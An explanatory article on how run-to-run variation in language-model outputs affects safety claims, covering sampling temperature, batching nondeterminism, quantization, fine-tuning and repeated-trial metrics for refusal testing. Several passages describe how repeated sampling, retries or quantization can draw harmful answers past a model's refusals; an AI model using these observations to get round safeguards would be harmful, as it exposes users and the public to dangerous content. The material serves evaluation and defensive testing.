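# Reliability and consistency of AI outputs as a condition of safety claims

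## What a safety claim says and why repeatable behaviour matters to it

In the evaluation of AI systems, reliability is how dependably a system behaves as required over repeated use under stated conditions. It has become a concern for AI safety because language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not always give the same answer to the same question. A model can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions one day and supply them the next, even though neither the model nor the request has changed. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators have to make safety claims about these systems, such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", and they base them mostly on tests. How strongly a test supports a claim depends partly on whether the behaviour the tester saw would occur again.

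Older branches of engineering define reliability precisely as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time, under a stated range of conditions, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes. The definition only works if somebody has already decided what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and which conditions the guarantee covers. Often nobody has decided these things for a language model, and much of the trouble with safety claims starts there, before any statistics are calculated.

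### Outputs as draws from a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely tokens, and an early pick can change much of what follows, since an answer that opens with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "I can't".

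So a prompt does not really have *an* answer. It has a probability distribution over answers, and each run (one execution of the model on one prompt) draws from it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write the quantity that a safety tester cares about as a probability. For a given query c,

risk(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], where x is an output drawn from the model's distribution p(x | c),

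and h is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For the bomb request this number might be 0, or 1, or 0.0003. A single run gives only a yes or a no. If the true value is 0.0003, the tester gets a "no" 9,997 times in 10,000, and nothing in that "no" distinguishes 0.0003 from zero.

Angell and colleagues describe safety testing as having two axes, the distribution of inputs that bring out harmful outputs and the distribution of outputs for any one input. They argue that most existing work explores the inputs (more topics, cleverer attacks) and samples one or a few outputs for each.

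### From a score to a statement about use

In the usual safety evaluation, an evaluator collects prompts, perhaps a few hundred harmful requests from a public test set, and runs the model on them. A grader (a person, a program or a second model) labels each output safe or unsafe. A score such as "refused 95 of 100" then summarises the labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls the whole set of procedures behind such a score a protocol in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The protocol covers which items the evaluation includes, how the evaluator formats the prompts and queries the model, and how the grader scores the outputs.

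The score covers a hundred outputs, but the claim is about how the system will respond to other prompts, at other times, inside a product. To get from the score to the claim, an evaluator has to assume that a rerun would produce roughly the same labels, that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send, that the model runs in the product as it ran in the test, and that the grader applies the same definition of "unsafe" as the author of the claim. Repeating the test on the same prompts tests only the first assumption, so a large number of repeats can look like more evidence for the claim than it is.

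The other assumptions concern validity, or whether the test measures what the claim is about. The International Network separates construct validity (whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world). It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. NIST, the US standards institute, lists construct validity among its open measurement questions because claims about what an AI system can do often do not match what the benchmark measured.

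A test can be repeatable but invalid. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hundred multiple-choice questions about which requests an assistant should refuse. The model might answer every question correctly in each of a thousand reruns, and the evaluator would still not know whether the model refuses those requests when a user makes them.

### Consistency, robustness and the dependably unsafe model

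Consistency and robustness are two parts of reliability that come up constantly in safety testing. Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same input runs again under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an inconsistent airline customer-service agent that grants a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, with the same query and the same policy. Robustness means keeping the same behaviour when the wording, format or surroundings change but the request does not. In their example, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should produce the same result. A model can have either property without the other. For instance, it may answer each exact wording identically every time but still switch between refusal and compliance when somebody rewords the request.

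"Reliability" is used in two senses that are easy to confuse. The older engineering sense includes how often a system fails, whereas Rabanser and colleagues deliberately design their reliability measures not to depend on how often it succeeds. In *New Paper*, a newsletter post on the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is about the rate of failures and reliability is about their nature. Excluding the rate is reasonable when comparing products whose success rates are already published. The older sense fits a safety claim better, because the failure rate is usually what is in dispute.

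Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency shows why a consistent agent is not necessarily safe. They run the agent several times on each task, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0. The maximum score of 1 goes to an agent that always succeeds, but also to one that never does, because (0 − 1)² = 1. If p were instead the share of runs in which a model refuses a harmful request, a model that gave out a bomb recipe on every run would also score 1. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what its user wants.

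Consistency makes evidence informative. If a model gives the same outcome on a prompt every time, a tester learns as much from one run as from a thousand, and that run will expose any failure on the prompt. An inconsistent model that occasionally complies with harmful requests at random may well do less harm in total than a consistent model that reliably complies with half of them, but a tester has to work much harder to find out how much harm the inconsistent model does.

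### Two models with the same score

An evaluator tests two hypothetical models on the same 100 harmful prompts, asking each prompt once. Model A always complies with the same five prompts and always refuses the other 95. Model B has a 5% chance of complying with each prompt. A therefore refuses exactly 95% of the prompts, while B refuses 95% on average, with chance moving the result a couple of points either way. Anyone who saw only these scores would think the two models behave in much the same way.

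Then the evaluator runs the whole set again. A fails on the same five prompts. B also fails on about five, but they are nearly all different ones, because each of its earlier failures has only a 5% chance of recurring. The gap widens with every pass:

| Runs of each prompt | Prompts on which A has failed at least once | Prompts on which B has failed at least once (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
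| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 |
| 20 | 5 | 64 |
| 100 | 5 | 99 |

The figures for B come from 100 × (1 − 0.95^n), where n is the number of runs, assuming the runs are independent. At n = 20, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so about 64 prompts are expected to fail at least once. The average failure rate of both models stays at 5%. The variation in A is entirely between prompts, because some fail and others do not, while in B it is entirely within prompts, because the same prompt fails only on some runs. On the consistency measure above, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9² = 0.81.

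Whether the difference between the two models matters in use depends on how often users send each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. Over 100,000 requests spread evenly across the hundred prompts, both models produce about 5,000 failures. But real requests are not spread evenly. If A's five weak prompts make up one request in a thousand, A fails 100 times. If a forum post makes those prompts popular and they grow to half of all requests, A fails 50,000 times. B fails about 5,000 times whatever the mix of prompts.

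An honest claim about A therefore has to state where A fails ("refuses these requests, except for questions about such-and-such"), and any overall rate for A needs a description of the traffic. An honest claim about B can give one rate for all requests, but it can't guarantee that any particular request is safe. It should also mention retries, because somebody who sends B the same request fourteen times has a slightly better than even chance of getting the harmful answer.

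A and B also need different repairs. For A, a developer would look for what the five prompts have in common, train the model on that topic or block it with a filter, and then test with new prompts on the topic, because five failures in a sample of a hundred probably mean that other prompts on the topic would fail too. None of this helps with B, which has no bad topic to block. B needs a repair that acts on every response, either more training to lower the probability of compliance on all prompts or a check on outputs before the user sees them. A check that catches nine in ten harmful outputs would reduce B's failure rate to 0.5%, but about ten of the hundred prompts would still fail at least once in 20 runs.

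Rabanser and colleagues similarly compare two agents of equal accuracy, and they clearly prefer the one that fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, because its owner can debug it and put guardrails around the weak part. That preference seems right for accidents, but less clearly so for deliberate misuse. If a prompt reliably makes a model fail, anyone who has the prompt can use it, and attackers may find it before the developer does. Model B has no such prompt, but an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed with any request. Real models generally fall somewhere between these extremes. They never fail on some prompts, nearly always fail on others, and fail unpredictably on the rest.

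### "Cannot", "will not" and "less often than"

People make safety claims in several forms without always noticing which one they are using, and run-to-run variation does something different to each.

The claim that a model cannot do something, such as write a working exploit for a certain class of software, is a claim about capability. One genuine success refutes it, however many other attempts fail. Inconsistency can therefore make the model look safer than it is. If it succeeds on one attempt in fifty, a single attempt will miss the capability 98% of the time, and ten attempts will all miss it about 82% of the time (0.98^10). The failed attempts are little obstacle to an attacker who can recognise working code.

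Poor elicitation, like chance, can hide a capability. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by adjusting prompts, reasoning effort and other settings. The International Network warns that without effective elicitation an evaluator can badly misjudge what a model can do, and that a prompt that does not suit the model reveals little about what a better prompt would bring out. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore always depends partly on how hard the evaluators tried. It would be more accurate to write that the model "did not, in 200 attempts, with tools available and the safeguards switched off".

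"It will not do X" is a claim about a model's conduct. For example, a developer may claim that its model declines to explain how to synthesise a poison, even if the model is able to. A single lapse refutes the claim. Angell and colleagues tested how well such claims hold up when the same request is repeated. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, worded plainly with no tricks to get round refusals. For each of five safety-trained models, they collected one greedy answer per request, and then 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. They counted an answer as harmful if the StrongREJECT grader scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

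| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each request was judged on one greedy answer, the claim "will not" looked true of more than 98% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, but it turned out false for 74% of them. These are small open-weight models, and the percentages probably do not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Counting requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is also very sensitive to grader errors, because an average of one false alarm per 10,000 answers would alone flag about 63% of requests. But the same grader was used for all five models and flagged fewer than a fifth of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can hardly explain all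 of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Scale makes the same difficulty worse. If the chance of a harmful output is one in a million per query and users send a million queries a day, the expected number is one a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. When a system draws its outputs from a distribution, testing alone can hardly support a flat claim that it "will not" produce a harmful output. A tester can support the narrower claim that it produced none in a given number of attempts under given conditions, which is already partly a statement about a rate.

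The claim "it does X less often than r" states a failure rate openly. One failure doesn't refute it, because the evaluator expects some and has to measure variation between runs to estimate how many. The difficulty is in defining "often", because an author can average in more than one way. Models A and B both satisfy "fewer than 6% of responses to these prompts are harmful", but only B satisfies "no prompt produces a harmful response more than 10% of the time", and only A satisfies "at least 90 of the 100 prompts produce no harmful responses in 20 runs". The International Network advises evaluators to choose the statistic that fits the purpose, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. A reader of a rate claim should find out which statistic the author used.

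How an evaluator combines repeated runs of one prompt should also depend on the form of the claim. A single success in k attempts counts against a claim that a model "cannot" do something (a measure called pass@k), while a claim that it "will not" do something must hold in all k attempts. Taking the majority answer, a common way to reduce noise, is wrong for both, because a model that complies with a harmful request in four runs out of ten would be labelled safe.

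The International Network's guidance mostly concerns capability and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). An evaluator supporting a "will not" claim can use its advice on protocols, settings and multiple trials per item, but should not treat compliance with the guidance as support for that claim.

### What a testable claim contains

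Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a well-defined failure, a well-specified operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the system will meet) and documented evidence. In practice these have to break down a little further before anyone can test the claim. Suppose a bank wants to release a chat assistant and its main worry is leaking customers' data. A claim that somebody could check would look like this:

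| Part of the claim | The bank's version |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Version 4.1, production instructions, temperature 0.7, output filter on |
| What counts as a failure | Showing any account detail of a person other than the logged-in customer |
| Unit counted | One conversation |
| Population of inputs | Conversations like those in last quarter's logs |
| Amount of use | 3 million conversations over the coming year |
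| Tolerated rate | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |

"Our assistant protects customer data" would fit on a slide more easily, but no result could show it to be false.

The version and settings belong in the claim because the evidence is about a particular configuration. Pan and colleagues require the owner to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, since results from the old configuration may no longer hold. The claim should also specify whether the safeguards are on. The bank's claim covers the assistant with its output filter, so a test of the model alone would not test that claim.

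The definition of failure can change the result substantially. Broadwater ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each at temperature zero on several models, including Google's small Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and counted failures in the same outputs under progressively wider definitions. When only harmful outputs counted, Gemma failed in 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS in 1.3%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Adding answers that failed to refuse but that the grader did not label harmful raised the rates to 19.5% for Gemma and 1.7% for GPT-OSS, or 11 to 1. Adding gibberish left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%, which reduced the ratio to 2.5 to 1. Gemma did worse under every definition, but the definition would matter to anyone choosing between the two models based on the size of the gap. Whether gibberish counts as a safety failure depends on the product, since it may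 be harmless in a chat window but serious in a system that passes its output straight to other software.

It matters whether a failure rate is measured per response or per conversation, because each response in a conversation is another chance to fail. If each response has a 1% chance of failure and failures are independent, a conversation of ten responses has about a 9.6% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^10). A developer who tests single responses and reports the result as the rate for conversations understates that rate nearly tenfold, probably unintentionally.

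The tolerated failure rate and the amount of use need to be set together. Over 3 million conversations a year, a rate of one in 100,000 allows about 30 leaks of account details. The bank may well have had about three in mind, in which case the rate has to be one in a million, which requires correspondingly more testing. It seems better to start from the number of failures the owner could accept and calculate the rate from that than to start from a rate that looks small.

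The confidence level of a safety claim limits how often the test would pass a system that should fail. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would pass no more than 5 times in 100.

The population of inputs is the hardest part of the claim to specify, and engineers disagree somewhat about it. Pan and colleagues think established reliability methods remain a usable foundation for AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability transfers directly to AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), because an agent may meet arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution of inputs over which to compute a failure rate. Each position looks right for some systems. A bank with three months of logged conversations has a population it can sample,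 at least for ordinary customers, but it would need a separate claim for attackers, who will send inputs that are not in the logs. The owner of a general-purpose agent that works on the web may have no population to sample, and should say so instead of quoting a failure rate.

### The case for asking once

Many evaluations still run each prompt only once or a few times, and the best reason for this is cost. In Broadwater's experiments, one graded response used about 1,800 tokens, including the grader's. Asking ninety prompts once therefore takes about 160,000 tokens, while asking each a hundred times takes about 16 million. With those 16 million tokens, an evaluator could instead ask 9,000 different prompts once each.

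Those extra prompts may well be more useful than repeated runs. Broadwater's set covered 18 risk categories with five prompts in each, and five prompts can easily miss a narrow gap in a category, even if each is repeated a hundred times. For a model like A, whose failures occur in particular places, repetition only confirms weak spots the evaluator has already found, and finding others requires new prompts. When the claim concerns an average rate over a wide population, using more prompts instead of more repeats is usually sensible even for a model like B. Institutions have accepted this trade-off in their guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

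An evaluator who runs each prompt only once cannot tell whether a refusal would hold on the next attempt, whether a failure comes from the topic or from chance, or which repair to try. If that run uses temperature zero (greedy decoding) and the product uses another temperature, the evaluator has also not sampled from the distribution that users will meet. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes greedy decoding as the dominant set-up in research on the robustness of these models. It argues that this gives over-optimistic results, because models that look robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful content a significant fraction of the time under more realistic sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more sharply that evaluators can certify a prompt as safe from one deterministic answer even when harmful completions have a substantial share of the probability.

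A harmful output from a single run is more informative than a refusal. One confirmed harmful output is enough to disprove a "will not" claim, and running a wide range of prompts once each is a good, inexpensive way to look for one. If a hundred prompts are each run once and the model refuses them all, that result is consistent with a model that never complies, but also with one that complies once in every few hundred requests. In a product that receives a million such requests a day, the second model would produce several thousand harmful answers daily.

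## Controlling the conditions under which a model is tested

A chat assistant might refuse a harmful request on Monday and answer it on Thursday. The software may have picked different tokens at random, or the server may have rounded its arithmetic differently. The system itself may also have changed, because the provider replaced the model or a colleague edited the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. An evaluator has to tell these causes apart. Users will encounter the random variation too, so its effect is worth measuring. But averaging the two results makes no sense if they came from different models.

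### Temperature and random seeds

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, usually written z. The software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model's response to a harmful request has only two plausible opening tokens: "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure", which begins a complying answer. If "I" scores 2 points higher, the probability of compliance at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(2/T)). That is 0.12 at T = 1 and 0.018 at T = 0.5, and it falls to zero as T approaches zero. An evaluator who tests at T = 0.5 when the product runs at T = 1 would underestimate the rate of complying openings by a factor of nearly seven.

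Testing at temperature zero also does not show how close the decision was. If the refusing token led by 0.01 instead of 2, the software would still pick it every time at temperature zero, but at T = 1 the model would comply in almost half of its runs.

A higher temperature is not always more dangerous. If "Sure" leads by 2 points, compliance is certain at temperature zero and drops to 88% at temperature 1. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on small models they had fine-tuned on ordinary question-and-answer data. The Llama-based models always gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7, while temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral-based ones. Inconsistency does rise fairly regularly with temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that 5–12% of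 harmful prompts changed label between runs at temperature zero and 13–24% at temperature 1, although grader noise explains part of the figures at zero.

Other sampling settings matter besides temperature. Fraser and colleagues also used min-p sampling at 0.1, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the two-token example at T = 0.7, "Sure" has a probability of about 5%, which is less than a tenth of the 95% for "I", so the filter removes it and the model never complies. Some programs apply the filter before the temperature, when "Sure" still has a probability of 12% against 88% for "I". "Sure" then passes the filter, and its probability falls to about 5% when the temperature is applied. Two laboratories could therefore report identical settings but measure compliance rates of 5% and zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*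 (2025) notes that some models, such as GPT-5, do not let the user set a temperature.

The random picks come from a number generator that starts from a value called the seed. The same seed gives the same picks if the scores are also the same, so a recorded seed helps a developer replay a failure. But an evaluator who runs a prompt a hundred times with a fixed seed has probably repeated one draw a hundred times. It is better to use a new seed for every run and record each one.

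### Why temperature zero still varies

Most commercial services give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature zero, when the software makes no random picks. This happens because of how computers add numbers.

Each token score is the result of a very large number of additions. Computers store the numbers being added with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

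Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of addition to the number of requests a server processes together. Servers handle several users' requests in a batch because this is much more efficient. When the batch is large, the software can give each core of the graphics processor whole sums to work through. With a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order depends on which of the processor's parallel cores happens to finish first. The usual operations that produce a token don't depend on this, and a server that received exactly the same set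 of requests twice would return exactly the same answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies batch size as the cause in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Usually the rounding differences are harmless, because the top-scoring token is well ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference of 0.001 in their scores can reverse their order, which changes the token chosen at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the same difference would move the probabilities by only about 0.00025. Once a different token is chosen, everything after it can change too, as with a random pick.

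Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City", and the completions diverged further from there. When the researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

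The rewritten operations are slower. In a separate test on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs without the fix, 55 seconds with the first version of it, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component. They had made little effort to optimise the fix, so the slowdown may well shrink. Taking about 60% longer is easy to accept in a test run, but much harder to accept when a company is paying for a large fleet of processors.

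### Whether batching changes refusals

Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so this experiment shows variation in the text but not in safety. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines refusals directly, in four linked studies at temperature zero.

The local study compared three small models' answers to the same prompts at different batch sizes. Labels changed in 0.51% of cases on safety prompts and 0.14% on capability questions, such as multiple-choice science. Kadadekar had 63 of the suspect cases reviewed by hand, and only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words, so the gap is weaker evidence that refusals are unusually fragile than it first appeared. The correction lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, although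 it rests on one reviewer's judgement.

A larger test, across 15 models, also failed to reproduce the gap between safety and capability. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. They changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. Models differed widely, from no changes at all to changes in 2.39% of cases. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict its position in that range, but the share of its outputs that changed in any way under batching predicted it very well (a correlation of 0.91).

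A further study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch affects a model's answers. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The researcher could also confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes that had a direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. That is too few cases to act on, but it is a reason to repeat the study with better monitoring.

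The clearest evidence that batching causes labels to change comes from Kadadekar, who used the serving program vLLM to rerun 55 cases that had already looked sensitive to batching. In vLLM's standard mode 22 labels changed, and in its batch-invariant mode none did. Because the cases were chosen for their apparent sensitivity, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes labels in general.

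At a rate of 0.16%, one or two labels would change in a test of 1,000 prompts. That hardly affects a refusal rate, but even one change could refute a claim that a model "will not" do something. For the most fragile of the 15 models, about 24 labels would change. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. An evaluator can easily check whether batching matters for a given model by running the same prompts one at a time, then at the product's batch size, and comparing the texts. If hardly any text changes, recording the batch size is probably enough.

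### Precision and further training

Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first and batching second, because quantization has much larger effects. Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Developers often quantize a model after the safety tests and then check only that it still writes well.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests on 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality score held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with GPTQ, the main quality score rose by 8 points while the refusal rate fell by 68. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled a large sample to check the original grader, and all nine cases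 still showed the same pattern.

Recording only that a model is "4-bit" does not identify the risk, because the effect on refusals also depends on the compression format. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 3 points according to the grader. With GPTQ and AWQ, which also use 4 bits, the largest changes were 51 and 57 points. Compression can weaken refusals, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that it can also strengthen them unintentionally. The evaluator has to test the compressed model itself, because neither its quality score nor the original model's result can replace that test.

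Further training, or fine-tuning, raises the same problem less visibly. In the study mentioned above, presented at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in 2025, Fraser and colleagues tested whether two training runs with the same data and settings produce equally safe models, as a company adapting a model to its own documents may reasonably assume. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions and repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. Including some variants, this produced 150 saved versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and calculated the share it fulfilled.

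Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. Two versions of the Llama model had the same data, settings and amount of training, yet one fulfilled 73% of the requests and the other 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap comes from sampling, because the test ran at temperature 0.7. The increase was much smaller when Fraser and colleagues kept the training questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones that the Llama model had written itself.

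The general direction is less settled than this one study suggests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Canadian institute, found that harmful answers mostly increased early in training and then declined. By the end, its two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Its conclusions also depended on the set of test prompts and the grader.

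A retrained model therefore needs to be tested again, even when the training procedure stays the same. Comparing one model trained with a method to one trained without it is also weak evidence that the method preserves safety, since a new random seed alone might produce a difference of the same size.

### Changes that nobody announces

A developer who runs an open-weight model can keep the file, but one who rents a model over the internet depends on the provider, who may replace the model behind a general name without notice. Many providers also offer dated versions, which evaluators should use where possible. However, a dated name identifies only the model, and the provider may also run filters around it and change them at any time.

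Fraser and colleagues ran part of their experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning made the open-weight models more harmful, but it appeared to make GPT-4o-mini safer. They suspected that OpenAI was applying additional safety measures they couldn't see, which is good for users but meant they could say little about the effect of fine-tuning itself. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions on political persuasion. They dropped those ten questions and finished with 430, so some of their results cover a slightly different test.

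The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, is easier to control but just as easy to overlook. Fraser and colleagues list it among the factors known to shift safety scores. An evaluator who leaves it blank is testing a different system from the one customers use. Products often insert the date, the user's name or the type of account into the prompt, so a single product may have thousands of slightly different versions.

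Tools also change. A search tool may return different pages tomorrow, and an updated software library may produce an error where it used to produce an answer. Evaluators can remove this variation by saving the tool's replies and reusing them in later runs. Because those runs will miss any failure that only a new reply would cause, evaluators also need some runs with the live tool.

When a result changes, an evaluator who saved the earlier test's configuration can look for the cause instead of guessing. Say the bank from the earlier example rents its model from a provider, and its assistant refuses 198 of 200 requests for other people's account details on Monday but only 189 on Thursday. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance. The evaluator restores Monday's system prompt, settings and saved tool replies, and reruns the test on Thursday. If the assistant again refuses about 198 requests,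 something the bank changed is responsible, and the evaluator can reintroduce the changes one at a time until refusals drop. If it still refuses only about 189, the cause is probably on the provider's side.

Rerunning a small fixed set of prompts every day helps catch changes in a model's behavior early. Borderline requests are more useful for this than blatant ones because the model's answers to them are more likely to change.

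### Fixed settings or the users' settings

There is a good case for holding every test condition constant. If two versions of a model run at temperature zero, with batch-invariant operations and saved tool replies, any difference between their answers comes from the versions. Developers need this control when they look for the cause of a failure or check whether a repair worked. It also requires fewer runs, because they don't have to separate a real change from random variation.

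Like any greedy test, a test under fixed conditions covers only one output for each prompt. In the two-token example, a tester could run the request a million times under fixed conditions and get a refusal every time, while one customer in eight received a complying answer at T = 1. A fixed test is therefore suitable for comparing versions, but it is a poor basis for a claim about failure rates unless the product runs under the same conditions.

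Testing under the users' settings gives a rate that applies to the product. It takes more runs, because the evaluator has to average over the random picks, and the evaluator can't tell from the rate alone why it changed. The evaluator also has to know the users' settings. Fraser and colleagues advise testing at every setting that users can reach, including some extreme combinations, which seems right for a service that lets customers choose the temperature. The bank's customers can't change any settings, so the bank needs to test only its production settings to support the release claim, and to keep a fixed version of the test for tracing problems.

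For that release claim, the bank might freeze, vary and record the following:

| Condition | Freeze or vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Freeze | Dated version name, or a fingerprint of the file if the bank holds it |
| Number format | Freeze at the product's | Bits and compression method |
| System prompt | Freeze the wording, vary the inserted details | Full text as sent in each run |
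| Temperature and other sampling settings | Freeze at the product's | All values, and the order in which the software applies them |
| Random seed | Vary in every run | The seed, where the provider allows one |
| Server load | Vary, with runs at quiet and busy times | Batch size if visible, otherwise the time of each request |
| Output filter | Freeze on, with a separate set of runs with it off | Filter version, and the output before and after filtering |
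| Tools | Use live tools, with saved replies for tracing problems | Versions and every reply |
| Serving software and hardware | Freeze where possible | Program version and processor type |
| Grader | Freeze | Version, instructions and settings |

The bank will be unable to fill in some of these entries, since a provider may not disclose the batch size or the number format. It should mark them as unknown, so that a later reader can see which explanations for a changed result are still possible.

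The record should also include every output in full, because a description of the conditions is often not enough to repeat a test on a commercial model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 published software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five were fit to run, and none fully reproduced its original results. If the bank's model is no longer available next year, nobody can rerun the test, but anyone with the saved outputs can still check the labels or apply a stricter definition of failure.

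## Asking the same question many times

Once the test conditions are recorded, an evaluator can measure how much a model's outputs vary under them. The evaluator sends each prompt k times, using a new conversation and a new random seed for every run, and labels every output. The evaluator keeps the labels grouped by prompt so that the results show how much the runs of each prompt disagreed, as well as the average over all runs.

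An average can stay nearly the same while individual labels behind it change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes running the same test four to eight times per model with greedy decoding. Between runs, 1.0–4.3% of the labels changed, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and one of the summary scores moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

The runs also must not influence each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for repeated trials are valid only when earlier attempts don't change the environment for later ones. A chatbot with memory switched on may treat the tenth identical request differently from the first, and an agent that deleted a file in one run can't delete it in the next. The evaluator therefore has to reset memory, files and accounts before each run.

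### The measures

A prompt's failure rate is the number of its runs that end in a failure, divided by k. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once over the runs. Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) measures how strongly the runs of a single prompt agree:

SSI = (count of the most common label) / (number of runs)

With three possible labels it ranges from 1/3 to 1, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its SSI is below 0.8.

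Evaluators have borrowed two more measures from tests of capability. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k (at least one of k runs succeeds)

pass^k = p^k (all k runs succeed)

If a model succeeds on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is almost exactly 1, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 0.43.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p, only that c runs out of n succeeded. The standard estimates, for k no larger than n, are

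pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second estimate is simply the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

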